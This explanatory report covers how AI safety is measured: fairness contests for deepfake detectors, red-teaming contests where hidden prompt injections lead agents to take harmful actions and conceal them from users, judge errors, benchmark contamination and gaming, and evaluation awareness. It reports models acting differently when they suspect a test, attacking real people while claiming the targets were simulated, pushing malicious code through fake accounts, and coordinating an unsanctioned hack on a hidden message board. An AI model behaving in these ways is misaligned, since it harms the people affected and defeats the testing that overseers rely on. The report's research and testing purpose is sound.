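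Critics object that worst-case scores are noisy and may rest on a handful of items. Hazirbas and colleagues' results partly support this. Their percentages imply that each of the five models wrongly flagged only two to seven genuine videos of people with the lightest skin type. A model that made two such errors could plausibly make none or seven on another sample of the same size. For the darkest type, the counts ranged from 35 to 73, so those results are much more reliable.

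The lowest of many scores also tends to be too low, because it partly reflects bad luck. SAFE video had about 50 clips per genuine source and 1,300 fakes. If LEmma1727's detector were equally good on all the sources, with its average AUC of 0.87, chance alone would give it a lowest score of about 0.84. Its actual lowest score was 0.83, so there is little reason to think it was weaker on any particular source. But Milan's 0.49 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly ±0.08, which is far too narrow for bad luck to explain the result.

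The organiser can best answer the critics by publishing the average and the worst-group score together, each with its interval. A buyer could then see that Milan's weakness on dashcams was real and that the differences between 0.81, 0.83 and 0.85 were too small to rank three teams. The organiser can also score the detector again on new clips from the apparent worst source, which removes the bias from picking the lowest result. More clips per group cost money, but leaving out the worst-group score would have hidden the failure on dashcams.

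### How calling every image fake won a fairness contest

A 2025 contest at the NeurIPS machine learning conference challenged entrants to detect AI-generated faces while treating groups of people equally. In *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection*, Hu, Wang and colleagues proposed six groups, combining two genders with light, medium and dark skin. They planned to rank each detector on four fairness measures and average the ranks. To qualify, a detector had to beat a baseline on an accuracy measure such as AUC. Accuracy was otherwise used only to break ties.

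According to TranSpread's *Fairness or folly?* (2026), the top two teams achieved near-perfect fairness by classifying every image as fake. Their detectors had 50 per cent accuracy and a 100 per cent false positive rate.

This worked because the four fairness measures compare results between groups, and the detector flagged every image in every group. Demographic parity compares the share of images flagged, which was 100 per cent in each group. Equalised odds compares the true and false positive rates, which were also 100 per cent in each group, so the third measure, which takes the largest of those differences, was zero. The fourth compares accuracy, which for a detector that flags everything is the share of fakes in each group, so it is equal if the groups have the same mix of fake and real images.

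An AUC requirement would not necessarily have stopped such an entry. The contest counted an image as fake if its score was above 0.5. Suppose a team takes a working detector and changes each score s to 0.5 + s/2, so that 0.1 becomes 0.55 and 0.9 becomes 0.95. The AUC stays the same because the order of the images does, but the detector now flags everything as fake. The entries may not have been deliberate tricks. TranSpread reports that the top-ranked team scored several versions of each image and kept the highest score, which would push scores towards "fake".

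*The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection* (Hu, 2026) acknowledges that fixed thresholds risk allowing trivial solutions. Early publicity did not mention this risk. AI News (2025) reported that the payments company Ant International had won the competition and was building the technology into its services, where it had a claimed detection rate above 99.8 per cent in all demographic groups. The product may use a different threshold from the contest entry, but a program can reach a detection rate of 100 per cent by flagging everything, so the claim is hard to judge without a false positive rate, which the article did not give.

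The organisers now recommend that teams report several trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. This would expose an entry that flags everything, but it doesn't determine which entry wins when one detector is slightly fairer and another slightly more accurate. Ranking entries by their lowest balanced accuracy in any group, at the same threshold as the fairness measures, would give a single order. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.5. A score that measures only the gap between groups can improve when a team makes its detector worse for the group it serves best, but this ranking wouldn't reward that change.

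## Red-teaming contests for language models and AI agents

A red-teaming contest records the failures that its participants found in the time they had and for the rewards on offer. Participants who get an agent to leak a customer's records prove that it can happen, but if nobody succeeds, the agent may be hard to attack, or the participants may have lacked the skill or spent their time on easier targets.

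NIST's AI centre, CAISI, helped publish the results of a 2026 contest and describes such competitions as a way to assess how secure AI systems are under adversarial pressure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of red teaming. One is existence proof, which finds examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of. The other is measurement, which produces attack success rates that people use to compare systems.

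### Finding flaws and estimating risk

A design that suits one use can be poor for the other. Suppose one in 20 attempts breaks model A and one in 1,000 breaks model B. If the organiser pays for every success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts can expect 50 successes on A or one on B. Most people will attack A, and the contest will reveal little about B.

If the organiser pays only for the first break of each model, someone will claim the prize for an easily broken model A within hours, and the other participants will move to a more robust model B. This is a better way to find B's flaws, but it makes the two models' attack success rates hard to compare, because A's rate would come from everyone's early attempts and B's from weeks of work by the most determined participants.

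To estimate risk, an organiser would assign participants to models at random, give each model the same number of attempts and choose scenarios that represent how people use the agents. Participants would then have to keep attacking models they had already broken, which wastes skilled labour if the aim is to find new flaws.

### The 2025 agent contest

Gray Swan's 2025 contest covered 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and its organisers added new scenarios in four weekly waves. Participants tried to make agents leak confidential information, adopt goals that conflicted with their rules, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the $171,800 prize pool rewarded the total number of successes, speed and first breaks, with several leaderboards to encourage different strategies.

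The contest was very productive as a search for flaws. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, with at least one success for every target behaviour on every model.

The success rates are harder to interpret. Direct attacks, in which the participant talked to the agent, succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions. Indirect attacks, in which the participant planted text in material the agent would read, succeeded in 27.1 per cent. The overall average of 12.7 per cent implies that indirect attacks had a weight of about a third. Equal weights would have raised the average to 16.4 per cent without any model being weaker. The organisers also warn that the rate for OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model joined late, when participants presumably already had attacks that worked on other models.

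Many attacks worked on more than one model. When the organisers tried successful attacks on the other models, those that had broken the more robust models were the most likely to transfer. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, with little more than the harmful request changed, worked for 58, 50 and 45 per cent of behaviours on three of Google's Gemini models, and for 33 per cent on two models from other developers. A single flaw can therefore account for many successes.

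### The 2026 contest in indirect prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest limited to indirect attacks. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an agent that was checking for urgent emails mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

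The contest had 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. It ran in three waves. The final results exclude the first, which had four scenarios, and cover the two main waves, which had 37. To make the comparison between models fairer, the organisers showed each participant the models under random names, in alphabetical order, with the first as the default. Participants therefore couldn't pick a model by reputation, and the default was in effect random. The organisers also removed exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and scenario.

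This left 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2 per cent. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. The success rate per submission was 12.8 per cent.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

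These rates would be higher if concealment weren't required. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and met the other criteria in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives 8.5 per cent. Opus met the other criteria in 23.7 per cent of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in about 2 per cent of attempts. The 16 and 2 per cent figures are more relevant for readers who worry about the action whether or not the agent hides it.

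Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences reflect the models rather than uneven effort, because 130 to 160 people attacked most of them. They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Opus was again the most robust, failing on 2.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last in the contest, failed on 45 per cent, fewer than Qwen3 VL (53 per cent) and Nova 1 Premier (51 per cent). The large gap between Opus and Gemini is therefore convincing, but Gemini's last place may have depended on which attacks people tried and how often.

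The reruns showed the same pattern of transfer as in 2025. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The organisers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. A simpler possibility is that the scenarios in which Opus failed, which supplied all 44 attacks, are easier for an attacker whatever the model. The organisers could separate the two explanations by comparing attacks within the same scenarios.

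The organisers describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. The results are not a true upper bound, though, because more skilled attackers, or the same ones with another month, might have done better. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters, so the rates apply to the models and not to the products built on them.

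### Why a success rate is not a probability of attack

Participants read the agent's reply, change the wording and try again, and they take what works on one model to the next. Their attempts are not independent random draws, so the success rate is not the chance that an attack will work. Removing exact duplicates still leaves copies with one word changed. In the rerun set, one person's family of nearly identical attacks accounted for 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models.

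The published 95 per cent interval for the success rate in scenarios where agents used tools runs from 4.68 to 4.96 per cent. An interval this narrow is justified only if every attempt was independent, and it is very little help in predicting how another 464 people would have done.

If attempts were independent and each had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

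1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. A low success rate per attempt is therefore little protection against someone who keeps trying.

The formula can be far too pessimistic as a forecast. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. The formula gives an 80 per cent chance of breaking a scenario with 324 attempts, so about 30 scenarios should have been broken, but participants broke only 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, since some scenarios probably received far fewer attempts than others. The scenarios also differ in difficulty. In an extreme case, one scenario in ten might have a success rate of 5 per cent and the other nine a rate of zero. The average would still be 0.5 per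 cent, but after 500 attempts on each scenario, an attacker would almost certainly have broken the first and none of the others.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for such differences. They assume that the success rate varies from one harmful request to another according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β). For large N, the share of requests that survive N attempts is then approximately

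[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Suppose α = 0.1 and β = 19.9, so the average rate is again 0.5 per cent. After 500 attempts on each request, the attacker would have broken about 28 per cent of them, compared with 92 per cent under the simple formula. Breaking half would take about 20,000 attempts per request instead of about 140.

Feng and colleagues tested this approach by using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their best method was off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a naive method. They also found that rankings can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

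The simple formula can also be too optimistic. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had broken Claude and GPT models on those same models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has one of these attacks would probably need only two or three attempts rather than hundreds. Also, n counts only attacks, so an agent that reads 500 emails a day faces 500 attempts only if all the emails are malicious.

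Comparisons between attacks are misleading when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for an older one. The new method was counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the older method got only one response per request. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so much of the difference may come from the counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated the plain harmful requests, with the model set to give highly varied answers. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 attempts. Another paper reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 attack methods, though it used a different judge.

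*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion that counts an attack as successful only if it works on every attempt. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten. The chance of at least one success matters more to someone defending an agent, because a single success may cause the damage. The chance of succeeding every time indicates whether an attack is reliable enough to use for testing other systems.

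### Instructions and incentives

Organisers also influence the results by what they tell participants to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. It identifies 13 ways instructions vary, including length, the range of harms, the use of examples and whether the organiser defines harm. Some instructions simply ask people to make the AI behave badly, while others give detailed rules and categories.

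To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. One language model followed each of the 45 versions to produce 100 attacks. The researchers ran these against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total, of which about 20,800 gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
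|---|---|
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad / intermediate / specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| With / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without a definition of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The instructions clearly affected the results, but the table doesn't show how an organiser should write them. Whether they included examples and definitions depended on the original template, and with only five templates, some other difference between them could explain the results. The level of detail also changed the task. A broad instruction about physical harm let the attacker choose any topic, whereas the most specific one required instructions for making a particular poison, so a lower success rate on the specific one doesn't mean that the attacker did worse work. Finally, the attacker was a language model, and people may respond differently to the same instructions.

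It is safer to conclude that organisers partly determine in advance what a contest will find. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. A privacy contest that produces no reports of financial fraud provides no evidence of how well the agents resist fraud.

There is less evidence about prizes. Incentives are one of the 13 features in the review, but they didn't apply to the simulations because the attacker was a program. An organiser could test the effect of prizes by randomly assigning participants to be paid either for every success or only for new kinds of failure, then counting the distinct flaws each group found.

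### People and programs

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a platform where users try to solve security puzzles involving language models. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle eventually solved it in 69.5 per cent of cases, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked entirely by hand.

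The gap in success rates doesn't show how much automation helps, because users chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack program may be better at the puzzles anyway. Mulla and colleagues' classification also favoured automation. They initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so people who gave up after a few tries lowered the manual success rate. A fairer test would have the same people solve puzzles with and without a program, in random order and with equal time. Even in these data, people working by hand were sometimes faster when they succeeded.

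The same dataset shows how much a few participants or targets can affect a rate. One user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total. The hardest puzzle received 55,201 attempts, of which 0.03 per cent succeeded. Across all puzzles, 1.97 per cent of attempts succeeded, but without the hardest puzzle the rate would be about 2.6 per cent.

These results end in March 2025 and are a poor guide to current automated attackers. They still support using both people and programs to look for flaws, as does *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which a crowd of people broke scenarios that one run of an automated search had missed. Programs have an advantage for comparing models because an organiser can give a program the same number of attempts on each model.

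### Judges that misread success

A contest with hundreds of thousands of attempts needs an automated judge, which is often another language model. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Suppose an agent's true attack success rate is 0.5 per cent, and the judge has a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 1 per cent. The measured rate would be about 1.4 per cent, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes would be false. Small judging errors therefore matter most for the most robust models.

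A judge's errors can also differ between models. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. It measures 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other because it makes different kinds of mistake on each. They cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error the judges rarely made with other models.

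*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to attacks, all of which a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of responses that people labelled harmful and harmless, the four judges did little better than guessing. They would probably have done much better on all responses, including easy cases such as plain refusals, but they could not be relied on to catch the fifth judge's mistakes.

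Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives a bigger problem. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would flag about ten in 10,000 attempts, so the attack would count as successful even if the model never did anything harmful. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Adding judges helped less because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict.

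*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also finds that the reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes replacing the judge's single verdict with a series of simpler tasks, which reduces false successes but misses more real ones. This tradeoff is reasonable for comparing attacks but worse for finding flaws, since a missed success may be the only example of a serious failure.

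Appeals like those in Gray Swan's 2025 contest help to identify successful attacks that the judge missed, but participants have no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly gives them credit. An organiser who wants an accurate attack success rate also needs people to check a random sample of the accepted attacks. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in the 2026 contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, which left less to the judge's interpretation. A language model still had to decide in most scenarios whether the reply concealed the attack.

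An accurate judge can't make up for a badly chosen task. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from one study and considered only one a clear violation of the policy the study was meant to test.

### Scoring the state of a simulated plant

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's effect on the system that the agents control, so it does not rely on a judge. It simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant, with five copies of a language model as the operators. An attacker sends messages while posing as, for example, a manager or a supplier, and has up to ten turns to adapt to the responses. The attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions, which the simulator determines from the plant's state.

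The organisers replayed the same 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. The attacks succeeded in 8.7 per cent of sessions against Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4 per cent against both GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5, and 12.1 per cent against Gemma 4. Fifty sessions succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have almost entirely separate weaknesses, but the figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. If each model had failed at random at its own rate, about 55 sessions would have defeated at least one model and almost certainly none would have defeated all four. Each model faced each session only once, so some of the failures may be chance events that would not recur. Running every session several times would show whether a model consistently fails on the same attacks.

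Measuring the plant's state makes the score less open to dispute, but it covers only harms that the simulator represents. Revealing a password without affecting the plant would not count as a failure. Some sessions begin with an accident under way, so an organiser has to run the same accident without an attacker to see how often the operators lose a safety function on their own. The method also requires the organiser to define the environment's safe and unsafe states in advance, which is easier for a bank transfer or a power plant than for misleading advice.

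### When contest attacks become training data

Developers can train their models on the attacks from a contest. After the 2026 contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, and gave the full dataset to the British and American government institutes. A common objection to such training is that the next models will learn to resist those particular attacks but not new ones, so their scores will improve more than their security.

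NRT-Bench gives a sense of how much success rates can differ between old and new attacks, even though nobody had trained the models on its attacks. In a separate experiment, the attacking program generated fresh sessions for two of the models. It succeeded in 23.7 per cent of them against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 11.4 and 8.7 per cent in the replay. GPT-5.4 mini was therefore the more vulnerable of the two in the replay but the less vulnerable in the fresh sessions. The replay difference came from only 17 successful sessions against 13, which could easily be chance. The difference between Haiku's two rates is too large to be chance, but adaptation may not fully explain it because the two sets of sessions were not the same.

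Participants in the 2026 contest also broke SecAlign 70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. This partly supports the objection, since training against one set of attacks did not stop people from finding others.

Training a model to resist known attacks is still useful. Most attackers copy what already works, and many of them could use the template that succeeded in 21 scenarios. If it stopped working, they would have to find something new. The training might also carry over to related attacks. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, failed on 16 per cent of the reused attacks, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference could come from a general improvement or from familiarity with similar attacks, and rerunning old attacks can't distinguish between the two.

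An organiser could test whether training protects a model against more than the known attacks by giving new participants both the old and the new version, under random names and in new scenarios. Suppose the old version fails on 40 per cent of the old attacks and the new version on 5 per cent. If new attacks succeed against both versions at nearly the same rate, the developer has mostly just blocked the known attacks. If they succeed much less often against the new version, the training has made it harder to attack in general. Gray Swan plans to repeat its contest with new scenarios and the latest models, and keeping a few old models in each round would make this comparison possible.

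## Shared safety benchmarks and the models that learn or recognise them

A shared safety benchmark is a set of test items and scoring rules that developers, buyers and regulators use to compare AI systems. Unlike a contest, it has no closing date and no fixed list of entrants. Attackers in a red-teaming contest can adapt to the model, but a benchmark's items stay the same, so developers can train against them for years.

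Safety benchmarks measure different things. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, counts unsafe answers to a fixed set of prompts. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI launched a ranking based on how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its tests of four leading models.

### Contamination and how to detect it

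Contamination is test leakage in which benchmark items, or close copies of them, end up in a language model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train on huge collections of web pages and people post benchmark questions in papers, forums and code repositories. A contaminated model may refuse the exact prompts in a safety benchmark but comply when somebody words the same request differently.

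There are several ways to look for contamination.

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Look for long runs of words from the benchmark in the training data | Few outsiders have the training data, and a search misses paraphrases and translations |
| Canary string | Put a unique random string in every copy of the benchmark, then see whether the model can reproduce it | People who repost the items may leave the string out |
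| Completion | Give the model half an item and see whether it supplies the rest word for word | A model can learn from an item without being able to recite it |
| Order test | See whether the model finds the published order of the items more probable than shuffled orders | It needs the model's probabilities, and fails if the training copy had a different order |
| New items | Compare scores on old and newly written items | The new items may be harder |

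The order test compares how a model rates the published order of a benchmark's items with how it rates random shuffles of them. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the benchmark has only a 1 in 100 chance of rating that order above all of 99 random shuffles.

Testing on new items is the most practical way to check a commercial model for contamination, because the tester needs only the model's answers. To find out whether the new items are harder, the tester can also run both sets on an older model whose training ended before either was written. Suppose the older model gives unsafe answers to 8 per cent of the old items and 9 per cent of the new ones, while the latest model does so for 2 per cent of the old and 6 per cent of the new. The new items seem to be about one point harder, so contamination is the obvious candidate to explain the other three points or so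 of the latest model's four-point gap.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also get an inflated score without contamination, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, which ranks models on general quality rather than safety. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into scores. Because the prompts are always new, memorising old ones helps little.

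In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some companies tested many variants privately and could withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

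The two sides disagree about how much this inflates a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena, the site's operator, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

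A rough calculation supports Arena's position on the part of the gain due to luck. After 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3000, or 0.9 percentage points, which is about 6 points on the Arena scale. The best of 27 equally good variants would, on average, score about two standard errors, or 13 points, too high. Votes cast after the release would gradually remove that error.

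They would not remove a gain from choosing between variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of one Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. They also submitted an identical model twice and got 1069 and 1052, a difference that Arena points out is within the margin of error. Arena regards a gain from choosing between different variants as real improvement, and says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that the variant Arena's voters like best may not be better at anything else. This objection is stronger for a safety benchmark, since a developer could pick the variant that happens to handle the benchmark's type of prompt well and leave users less protected against other kinds.

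Access to data was unequal too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. Arena complained that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8 per cent when the true figure was 40.9 per cent. Most of that dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones, at 8.9 per cent, and the two groups together received 38.6 per cent.

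Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't measure the gain on the live site. This objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can get much better at one platform's type of prompt without improving much elsewhere.

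Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena planned a milder change. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, the site would mark the score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct a score inflated by luck, but the developer could still choose the variant that suited the site.

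### Hidden prompts in AILuminate

MLCommons keeps the official set of AILuminate prompts, which determines a model's grade, confidential. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes this set and a practice set. Each has 12,000 English prompts drawn at random from the same pool, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Developers can get the practice set on request, and a tenth of it is public. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to see whether a model does worse on them.

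Language models judge the answers, and MLCommons keeps the details of those judges secret too. A developer with a copy of a judge could use it as a filter to block every answer it would mark as unsafe. The product would then get a perfect score even if some of its answers were unsafe. MLCommons also forbids developers from studying the hazard topics to train a model to selectively refuse questions about them. Without this rule, developers could easily get a good grade through refusals, because a model that refused every prompt would give no unsafe answers.

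The hidden prompts are most exposed during the test. In the SAFE contests, competitors handed over their detectors and the organisers ran them offline. Companies rarely hand over their commercial language models, so a tester usually has to send the prompts to the company's servers, where staff could record them. Ghosh and colleagues list this as one way the benchmark could fail. MLCommons doesn't let developers order a test whenever they like, which limits how often they receive the prompts and the grades. It also relies on new prompts to reveal whether old ones have leaked.

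Replacing more prompts makes it possible to detect smaller differences in a model's performance. Suppose MLCommons replaces 1,200 of the 12,000 official prompts, and a model gives unsafe answers to 5 per cent of the old ones and 8 per cent of the new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so the three-point gap is clear evidence of a problem, provided the new prompts are no harder. Each hazard would have only 100 new prompts, and the standard error for a single hazard would be about 2.8 points. If a developer had trained on the leaked prompts for only one hazard, a refresh of this size could easily miss it.

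The practice set could leak information about the official set even if nobody saw an official prompt. MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of an original, or seed, prompt. If variants of the same seed ended up in both sets, training on the practice prompts would also prepare a model for the related official prompts. Keeping all variants of a seed in the same set would prevent this.

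The licence offers only partial protection. Ghosh and colleagues' checklist says the licence prohibits training on the sample prompts, but the public tenth is available under a Creative Commons licence that permits any use with attribution. The checklist also records that MLCommons had not added canary strings to the sample or started searching the internet for leaked test prompts.

### What the grades show

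AILuminate grades a system by comparing it with a reference system. According to MLCommons, "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference, "Very Good" means fewer than half as many, and "Excellent" means unsafe answers to less than 0.1 per cent of prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the first version's results, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was graded Very Good and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were graded Good. Those models date from 2024, so their grades are a poor guide to current models.

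MLCommons' later *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* tests 39 unnamed systems on the same hazards, with and without jailbreaks. Three were graded Very Good without an attack, and none was graded above Good under attack. Jailbreaks lowered the grades of 35 systems, 29 by one level and six by two.

The other four may also have become less safe, since the grades are so broad that a model can get worse and keep the same one. On the scale published with the results, a model is graded Good if 7.7 to 23.1 per cent of its answers are unsafe, so that share could triple without changing the grade. This may be why Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that safety fell in all the models tested, although four kept their grade. An advantage of broad grades is that developers can learn less from them about the hidden prompts than from exact scores.

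Hidden prompts are still fixed, but an attacker can adapt. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pilot study in which the company PRISM Eval used a program to improve its attacks, raising their effectiveness from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. A good AILuminate grade is therefore much weaker evidence of a model's safety against a determined attacker than of its safety with ordinary users and people who copy known tricks.

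### When a model recognises the test

A language model's output can depend on signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company or an oddly convenient opportunity to break a rule. These signs are common in tests but rarer in ordinary work, which creates a distribution shift between evaluation and use. Forensic contests did not have this problem, because a deepfake detector's output depends only on the clip.

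The size of the resulting error depends on four quantities. Let q be the share of test cases that the model treats as tests, and r the share of ordinary cases that it treats as tests. Let b(test) and b(real) be how often it misbehaves when it treats a case as a test and as real. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

misbehaviour in use − misbehaviour in the test = (q − r) × (b(real) − b(test))

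For example, suppose a model treats 90 per cent of test cases and 10 per cent of ordinary cases as tests. It misbehaves in 1 per cent of the cases it treats as tests and 5 per cent of those it treats as real. The evaluation will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.4 per cent, but the rate in ordinary use will be 4.6 per cent. The error disappears if the tests are indistinguishable from ordinary use, or if the model behaves the same way whether or not it treats a case as a test.

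In 96 per cent of episodes in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider the possibility without acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses a narrower figure from Anthropic, the model's developer. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for the better. Without such an estimate, nobody can calculate the error in the formula.

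XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Testers could look for an effect of this awareness by giving a model pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether they contain signs of a test. Different behaviour within the pairs would show that these signs affect the model, although it might still suspect that the supposedly realistic version is a test.

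Recognition can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In simulated recreations of the situation, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised deserves less weight, because it may depend on the recognition.

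Testers often learn that a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning, so they may miss cases in which the model doesn't write this down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### Keeping the scoring from the tested system

In 2026, OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

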